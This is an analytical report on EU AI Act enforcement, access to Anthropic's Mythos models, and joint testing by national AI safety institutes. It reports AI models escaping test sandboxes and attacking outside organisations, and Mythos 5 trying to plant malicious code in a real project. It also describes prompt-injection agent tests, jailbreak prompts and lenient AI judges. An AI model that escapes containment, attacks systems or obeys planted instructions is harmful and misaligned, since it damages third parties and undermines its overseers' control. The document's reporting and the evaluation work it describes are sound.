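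An earlier European Commission list, from April 2026, had 28 signatories. Eight small firms are no longer on it and one has joined. Only five to 15 companies in the world train models above the threshold, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of the Code's reach. The signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google matter far more than those of all the small firms together.

Signing the Code brings modest benefits that other companies don't get. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Signatories also get a seat on the taskforce, where they can argue about what the Code means before anyone faces a penalty.

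Meta said publicly in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act (Shah, 2025, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). Refusing to sign does not exempt Meta from any part of the Act. It has to show by other means that it complies, and the AI Office can fine it just as it can fine a signatory. The Code could attract most of the leading American developers, when a purely voluntary text might not have, because they had to meet the same law whether or not they signed.

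By August 2026, about 190 organisations, including Meta, had signed another voluntary EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, discusses the absence of Chinese developers. The only Chinese signatory it names is the computer maker Lenovo. It argues that Chinese developers could run into Chinese limits on sending advanced models abroad if they signed, and would face higher compliance costs in Europe if they did not. European demand for their models is growing. Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen models into some of its industrial software, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek.

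### The powers in force since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model through an API or to its source code. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such power, and Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1.

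The Commission can also order a provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often settle without a formal finding against them.

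Under Article 101 of the Act, fines for any breach by a model provider can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limit applies when a company ignores an information request. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* correctly gives 3% of turnover for this breach, while Christoph incorrectly gives 1%.

The AI Office has a small staff for this task. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 employees in July 2026, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the first tool of choice, with the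 formal powers in reserve.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August. Mondaq gives the date as the 29th, while Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives it as the 24th in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. Some recipients were Chinese, according to Arab48.

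Two incidents that summer gave the requests more weight. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. The Commission is also building its own secure facilities to test the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

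OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November the Office sent the two companies further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports the explanation that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave journalists in Lisbon. She said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

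The deadlines in the incident rules start only when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so they are of little use if the developer does not notice that its agents have broken into another company's systems.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. It had not done so by 6 December, when Stanciuc's (2026) *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* reported that the Commission was still assessing their replies. The Commission has not announced a fine, an order to change a model or a compulsory evaluation.

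Any case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers cited by Constantin think this puts them outside the AI Office's powers. Bloomberg's sources think the Office could instead treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code gives that view some support, because its signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, accept that risk management covers a model's whole life, including development before release. But a voluntary code cannot widen the law it helps companies follow, so if the exemption covers these tests, breaching the Code would not be enough for a fine.

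The outcome matters beyond these two companies because, if the exemption holds, the EU's rules will have much the same gap as the Council of Europe's convention. A model could then do serious damage before the rules for released models applied to it.

A decision may take a long time. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened a case against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The Commission issued X's first fine under that law, for €120 million, in December 2025, two years after it opened the case.

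### What a fine would cost, and what leaving would cost

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only to companies with revenue below €500 million. Using the previous year's revenue helps companies that are growing quickly. If a company's revenue doubled from $25 billion to $50 billion, its limit would be $750 million instead of $1.5 billion. Conglomerates fare worse because the 3% applies to everything they sell. Christoph puts Alphabet's maximum at more than €9 billion.

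Whether the EU market is worth more than the fine depends on two numbers that have to be assumed. One is the EU's share of the company's revenue. The other is the margin, the part of that revenue left after the cost of serving European customers. With revenue of $50 billion, leaving the EU would cost the following amounts in lost earnings each year:

| EU share of revenue | Loss at a 30% margin | Loss at a 50% margin |
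|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.75 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 15% | $2.25 billion | $3.75 billion |
| 25% | $3.75 billion | $6.25 billion |

In the middle row, leaving the EU for a year costs more than the maximum fine at either margin. At a 50% margin, the two costs are equal when the EU supplies 6% of revenue. A company above that level would rather pay one maximum fine than lose the EU market for a year, so the power to take a model off the market is a stronger threat than the fine.

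It is also the harder one to use, because European companies would lose access to the model too. This happened to them in June 2026, when American export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide. Some customers would switch to Chinese models that they can run on their own computers, which would reduce the disruption. But none of the developers of those models has signed the Code, and the AI Office could hardly recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

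The fine has to outweigh whatever the company gains by breaking the rules. Suppose a new model would add 10% to the same company's worldwide revenue, or $5 billion a year, at a 50% margin. Each week of delay then costs it about $48 million. If the maximum fine were certain, it would be worth delaying the release by up to 31 weeks to avoid it. If the chance of that fine were one in five, it would be worth delaying by only about six weeks. This calculation leaves out reputational damage and possible repeated fines, but it shows why the Commission's first cases matter so much, since developers will use them to estimate the chance of a fine.

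The company could also delay the release only in the EU. If Europe supplies 15% of the extra revenue, that would cost about $7 million a week instead of $48 million.

### Does the Code change models outside Europe?

The Brussels effect occurs when companies follow an EU rule worldwide because they find one standard cheaper than several. Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term, lists several conditions for it, including a large market and a regulator able to enforce its rules. Companies must also be unable to easily separate what they sell in Europe from what they sell elsewhere, which is the condition most in doubt for AI.

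Sceptics think a developer can sell the same model everywhere and do some extra paperwork for Brussels. Much of the Code fits that description, since a company can write a framework, file a model report and notify the AI Office of incidents without changing its software. A company can also hold a product back from Europe. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its image-capable Llama models from EU users, citing unpredictable regulation.

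The opposing argument is that the Code also affects models sold outside Europe, because many of its measures act on the model itself. Developers train a frontier model once, at great expense, and are unlikely to train a second one for Europe. If they filter dangerous material out of the training data or teach the model to refuse certain requests, American users get the same model as European users. Securing the model only in Europe would do little, because a thief needs only one copy and will take it from the least protected server. A company that learns from a European risk assessment that its model can help someone make a pathogen will also know this when it sells the model in America.

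Other safeguards are easier to limit to one region. A developer can filter requests from European users more strictly, or give them access later. So the Code could in principle have a much larger worldwide effect through training, security and testing than through filters and release dates.

Developers' publications do not show that the Code has changed their safety practices much. Anthropic and OpenAI issued their first safety frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, all before the Code existed. Also in May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such documents. The Code's drafters built on these practices, and the overlap was large enough for *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) to compare existing industry practice with the Code's measures. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with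 EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety work fits the Code. OpenAI may have changed its practices to suit the EU, or it may have described what it was already doing in the EU's terms.

There is better evidence that the Code has influenced how people outside Europe write safety frameworks. A month after the Code appeared, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for developers. The template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), draws primarily on the Code's safety chapter and secondarily on the companies' existing policies.

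The Code may also influence laws outside the EU. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, all of which resemble parts of the Code. But California's legislature had passed a bill with similar ideas in 2024, before the Code's first draft, so both may draw on the same earlier proposals. The California law is stricter than the Code about publication, but its penalties are much lower, at most $1 million per violation. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. It sorts AI systems by risk and sets extra duties for models above a computing threshold, though that threshold is ten times as high as the EU's and the largest fine is about $20,000.

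On this evidence, the Code has probably changed what developers must disclose more than what they build. Anthropic and OpenAI could once rewrite their frameworks without telling any government, but they must now send each new version to a regulator that can question it and, since August, fine them. This change is worthwhile, but there is no public sign that the Code has stopped or delayed the release of a frontier model anywhere, and the companies might have made many of their safety improvements without it.

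### Delay and pressure

The model rules went ahead on schedule, but the EU postponed another large part of the AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems. These cover AI in areas such as hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, and were due to apply on 2 August 2026. A law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days before that date and postponed the rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

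According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. This reason has some merit, because companies would have had to comply without an agreed way to show that they did. But frontier developers had no harmonised standards either, and the EU did not postpone their duties. They had the Code, which probably helped to protect the model rules by removing the best technical argument for delay.

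The delay may also have had a political cause. The high-risk rules would have burdened thousands of European companies, while the systemic-risk rules affect a handful of mostly American firms. The delay therefore looks more like a response to European business than a concession to Washington, which would probably have softened the rules for American developers first. American complaints may still have contributed. Although the omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, it also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

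American pressure falls more directly on enforcement. When the Commission announced in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay a very big price. The Commission went ahead, and etailment reports that in September Google changed how it presents search results. The Commission has shown that it will fine an American technology company despite such threats, but not yet that it will do so over AI safety. Bloomberg notes that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could further raise tensions with the United States.

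The EU is also trying to build a wider agreement from its own rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels has renewed its push for a global AI pact since the American midterm elections, through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The Code already requires signatories, when they identify risks, to take account of information from the International Network of AI safety institutes if the AI Office has endorsed that information for this purpose.

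Information flows less easily in the other direction. The AI Office receives unredacted frameworks and model reports that most governments never see, but the Act requires it to keep them confidential. It can therefore share its methods with testers in London, Tokyo or Seoul more freely than what a developer has disclosed about a particular model.

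## Who was allowed to test Claude Mythos in 2026

The EU spent months asking for access to Claude Mythos before its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026. Anthropic had judged the model too good at hacking to release to the public. Britain's AI Security Institute, which cannot compel a company to do anything, tested it in April, and an EU agency started testing a later version in September. Between the two tests, the US government barred all foreigners from Mythos for 18 days.

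Four versions appeared during the year: Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. Fable is the version for the general public, with stricter safeguards.

### April: one foreign government gets in

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and claimed it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for fixing such flaws before attackers find them. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) counts 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 unnamed organisations. US government agencies also had access. Glasswing members could use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*.

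The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. The institute published its findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* six days after the model's announcement. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that required breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

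The institute also built a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target. Governments without access to Mythos could at least read these results.

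### May: the Commission keeps asking

*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that by 11 May the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times and still had no access to the model. Anthropic had missed a European Parliament hearing the week before, citing short notice. Thirty members of the Parliament wrote to the Commission to demand access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

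George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's dealings with governments, offered the Commission the company's own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, describes this as a competitor presenting itself as the alternative. The offer also let the Commission point to a rival that had been more forthcoming than Anthropic.

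EU officials met Anthropic's leaders in San Francisco in the last week of May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the company had told the Commission over the following weekend that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. ENISA had only an offer, though some outlets ran headlines announcing that it had access. A source at the agency told Pisonero Hernández (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*) that nothing was confirmed and that the two sides still had to agree on how to keep the model secure in Europe. According to the Lithuanian news report *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos* (diena.lt), they also had to settle what access Anthropic would get to EU systems through Mythos.

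ENISA was also offered a different kind of access from Britain's. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between access for governments that want to assess a model, for independent evaluators who check its safety, and for defenders who use it to repair their own systems. Glasswing was for defenders. An agency with that kind of access can learn a lot about its own software without finding out how the model behaves when its safeguards are off.

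### June: the directive

In the weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, the US government, the British institute and several private organisations tried to break its safeguards. Three days after the release, Anthropic received the export-control directive that led it to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no exemption for allied governments or their testers.

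Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the danger. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that involved asking Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check Anthropic's account. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), US senators complain that the Commerce Department and Anthropic then negotiated for 18 days out of public view.

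More is known about the legal basis. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the directive required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access, and it relied on two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
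- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it demand a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Both were a stretch. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, as opposed to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its source code. It had also advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests some legislators thought the department lacked this power. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, while the directive covered every foreigner, including those on Anthropic's staff.

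An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down. Because the government has withdrawn it, a court may never decide whether it was lawful, and nothing prevents the department from issuing another.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", all American organisations, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the directive, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed foreign partners. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer to ENISA "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude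 Mythos access* (2026).

The directive almost certainly cut the British institute off from both models, since Anthropic removed them for everybody and the exemption of 26 June helped only Americans. Chatham House counts foreign safety institutes among those whose access the US government restricted. However, there is no public record of a particular test that had to stop, and the gap was short. The institute's report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Mythos 5 that it ran in July, when ENISA was still waiting for access.

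### September: Britain loses a model and the EU gains one

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations. This was the first time the British institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment in August of how losing access to the newest models would affect Britain, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting.

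On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts Anthropic with OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and had it in ENISA's hands within about a week. ENISA had waited for Mythos for five months after the first announcement and a little over 100 days after Anthropic's offer. The American directive was in force for only 18 of those days. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story, attributes the delay to months of wrangling over the type and scope of access and to continuing uncertainty about foreign users after Washington eased the ban. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1.

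Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to put American testers ahead of the British institute. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an unnamed official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint. A British official confirmed the request, according to a Bloomberg story that Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

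The evidence for September is thinner than for June. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed in writing to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Anthropic's latest model, but the reason is uncertain. Some British officials suspected that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 at the US government's request. According to Minval Politika, nobody had confirmed this, and Anthropic declined to comment. The later report makes the suspicion more plausible but does not prove it.

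The policy also seems to conflict with the institute's test of GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, unless American officials had finished with Astra first. In that case the policy makes Britain second rather than excluding it. That is a much smaller loss, though a tester who gets a model two days before release can't do much with it. Evidence from November supports this milder reading. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the institute tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release.

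### Japan, India, Canada and the rest

In late May, Britain's institute was the only one outside the United States that had Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star. Similar institutes in Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore therefore did not have it. The information these countries got was mostly second-hand. Anthropic reportedly agreed in mid-May to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities whose members include Canada, India and Japan. Officials could learn about the risk to their banks from such a briefing, but they could not test the model themselves.

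At the G7 summit in June, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced models, but RUSI judged that nothing conclusive came out of the summit. Canada and Japan belong to the G7, but India does not. From 1 July, all three countries could use Fable 5 as ordinary customers, with its safeguards on. In September, however, Anthropic still described Mythos 5.1 as available only to American organisations.

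Access for defenders has since become easier. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos through one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. That may help a Japanese bank or an Indian hospital find flaws in its systems, but it does not let their governments examine a model before its release.

### Why Britain came first

The best-documented explanation is the institute's skill at testing. It has tracked AI models' hacking abilities since 2023 and built harder tests as the models improved, with £360 million in government funding. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, contrasted its "proven track record" with the AI Office, which he called an unknown quantity. A quick and credible evaluation was also useful to Anthropic, which was publicly claiming that its model was too dangerous to sell. But skill cannot explain what happened in September,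 because the institute had not become worse at testing.

Law also suggested that Anthropic wanted to limit the risk of leaks, and its talks with ENISA about "secure access" support this. But OpenAI needed only about a week to give ENISA its most powerful model, so either the European arrangements were good enough by then or OpenAI asked for less. Britain's own arrangements also had flaws. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during the institute's test in July.

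Earlier dealings with the companies probably mattered about as much as skill. The institute had already tested Anthropic's models under voluntary arrangements, and it has no power to fine developers. RUSI finds that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it can fine them. That may be why Anthropic made its offer to ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act. OpenAI was less cautious and dealt directly with the AI Office in May.

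Britain's relationship with the United States is the weakest of the four explanations. The White House reportedly opposed giving Mythos to more organisations in the spring, but Britain already had it by then. The relationship may have kept anyone from objecting to that. Even so, Britain got no exemption from the June directive, and in September the White House singled out the British institute by name.

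### Whether the EU's legal powers helped

The Commission could not compel access until 2 August, but in May its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that once the powers began it would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed". Anthropic made its offer about three weeks later, and ENISA had the model less than six weeks after the powers took effect. This timing is what one would expect if the law had put pressure on the company.

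It is also consistent with the two sides having simply finished negotiating. The offer came two months before the powers existed. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" and, as The Next Web points out, has not said whether political or legal pressure produced the deal. It has announced no formal order to hand over Mythos. ENISA also received an older version nine days after a newer one had appeared, which would be odd if a regulator had used a right to inspect the latest model.

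The Commission may not have had that right, because the AI Act covers models that companies offer in the EU, and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. If it didn't, a developer can keep its most dangerous model outside the Commission's authority by not selling it in Europe, even though someone could still use the model to attack Europeans. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, so if Anthropic sells Fable in Europe, the Commission may be able to ask to examine the underlying model.

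The approaching powers probably strengthened the Commission's position in the talks, but no public evidence shows that Anthropic would have refused without them.

### Goodwill, legal right and a third government's veto

Britain relies on the companies' goodwill to test their models. This can produce very good access. In the July test, for example, Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general-release models. But the company decides which version to hand over and when, and it need not explain a refusal. The tester therefore has a reason to avoid annoying the company, even if it never acts on that reason.

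Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act give the Commission a legal right to access, which a company cannot withdraw if relations worsen. But this right may be slower to use, and its details are unsettled. RUSI notes that the EU's Code of Practice does not define the "appropriate access" that outside evaluators should receive.

Either kind of access can fail if the developer's home government forbids it. Suppose the Commission ordered Anthropic to let it evaluate Mythos while another American directive prohibited foreign access. Anthropic would have to violate one or the other. The Commission's strongest threat is to take a model off the European market, but the directive would already have done that. The Commission could still fine Anthropic, which would argue that compliance was impossible. Wilfully violating American export controls is a crime, so the company would very likely obey the American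 directive.

The US government may not need to issue a directive. In September it made a request that Anthropic was badly placed to refuse. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Anthropic was still fighting that designation in court in July. In September the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It is hard to tell from London whether a company has changed its own mind or been told to.

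## The International Network of AI safety institutes

The American AI testing office founded the International Network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The network was meant to help testing offices in member countries work together. Both the United States and Britain belonged to it in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. Britain now coordinates the network, and the United States is still a member.

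### Ten members and no way to apply

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the EU and ten countries agreed to create a network of AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The Network began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office represents the EU.

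The founding statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) covers research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It sets out intentions but imposes no duties on members, who "plan to work towards" common testing practices and may share the results of their own evaluations "as appropriate".

The founders were mostly the governments that had signed the Seoul text. Shortly before the launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that Kenya had joined the list and that Germany and Italy would take part only through the EU. The Network had no formal procedure for deciding eligibility. Its organisers called the ten founders the "initial" members, but no others had joined by July 2026.

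India went to the Seoul summit but was not among the governments that agreed to start the Network. It sometimes appears on lists of countries with an AI safety institute, although its institute isn't running yet. The government announced the institute in January 2025, two months after the Network's launch, and advertised for a director in May 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reports that in October an official of the country's AI programme said the institute had yet to be formally created. The simplest explanation for India's absence is probably that it has no working institute to send.

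The Network still has no Chinese member, for political reasons. Adan, Guest and Araujo expected the United States and its allies to resist admitting the Chinese government, and suggested letting in individual Chinese researchers or university centres as observers.

### One model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in the weeks before the launch. They used Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone could download, and three public benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for it, but the institutes mainly wanted to find out whether three governments would get the same result from the same test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on those two:

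| Institute | School maths problems (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The institutes compared their code and found that a software problem had caused Singapore's low maths score. They had extracted the model's answers in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Once they had removed these differences, their scores were within 1.6 points of each other.

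Debugging couldn't close the gap in reading comprehension scores, because the American testers had put more work into prompting the model. They had it reason step by step and refined their instructions, while the British and Singaporean testers gave it basic ones. If a law had set a threshold score of 80, the same model would have been above it in the American test and below it in the other two. In tests of a dangerous capability, a difference like that could decide whether a developer has to add safeguards.

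Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili.

### Ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the second exercise, published at the Paris summit in February 2025, which tested whether safeguards hold in languages other than English. The institutes again chose models that anyone could download: Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. They translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts were requests for help with violent and non-violent crime, breaches of privacy and violations of intellectual property, or attempts to jailbreak the model.

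*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages and that another AI model judged whether each response was acceptable. Staff at the institutes then judged the responses in the languages they knew.

The human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. Results in other languages were generally within 10 to 15% of those in English, though English did worse than the rest on privacy. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them gave an acceptable response only about half the time.

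The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. It often accepted responses that included a warning, even if the model went on to help. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named person. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended getting legal advice. The AI judge accepted this response, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the test.

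Translation also raised questions of local law. Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese responses under Canadian law and found that some supposedly harmful requests were legal. One concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

Britain led a second strand, on hacking, and ran Mistral Large on a public benchmark and on one that France had built for its own use. The United States only commented on the analysis. All the participants used Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, which saved them much of the reconciling they had needed in November. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating the results as a judgment on whether any system is safe to release.

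### Agents, without the Americans

The other nine members ran the third exercise without the United States and published the results in July 2025. American representatives did attend the Network's meeting in Vancouver that month, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

This exercise tested agents, which are models that plan and use software tools. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group was ambiguous, so a careless agent might, for example, send private information to the wrong person.

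*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for a larger, closed model and 23% for a smaller, free-to-download one. These rates exaggerate the danger somewhat, because an agent could fail an ambiguous task by being unable to use its tools, and agents often failed to carry out harmless tasks. Some agents also realised that the test was a simulation. One invented a false identity for a social security application and added advice on using such simulations responsibly.

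AI judges did worse here than in the second exercise. Two of them disagreed with human reviewers on an average of about 23% and 28% of tasks, respectively, and were usually more lenient. They classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, had no institute that could help.

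Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking part of a joint testing exercise, using two open-source models. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the amount of text an agent could process on each attempt produced almost no extra successes. The agents also ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. A government that takes a low score as evidence that a model is safe may therefore be relying on a broken test.

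Every model that the Network has named was free to download, so no developer had to give permission. The institutes did not name the models in the third exercise. Some were closed, but Seah and colleagues describe no special access to them. No exercise is known to have included an unreleased frontier model of the kind that Britain tests under its own agreements with developers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no fourth exercise as of October 2026.

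### Dropping "safety"

Slides from the Korea AI Safety Institute show that the Network had no settled chair between the Paris summit in February 2025 and July. The Trump administration had meanwhile renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety".

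In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, where the Network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The timing suggests that the members were also accommodating Washington, although Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name.

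The new name probably changed the Network's public language more than its work. All three joint tests had already been about measurement. But the founding statement referred to minimising harm from advanced AI, while the British announcement put more weight on public trust as a condition for adopting AI.

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement from San Diego. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that they agreed, among other things, on practices few testers would object to: evaluators should state their objectives, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, estimate uncertainty and consider different languages.

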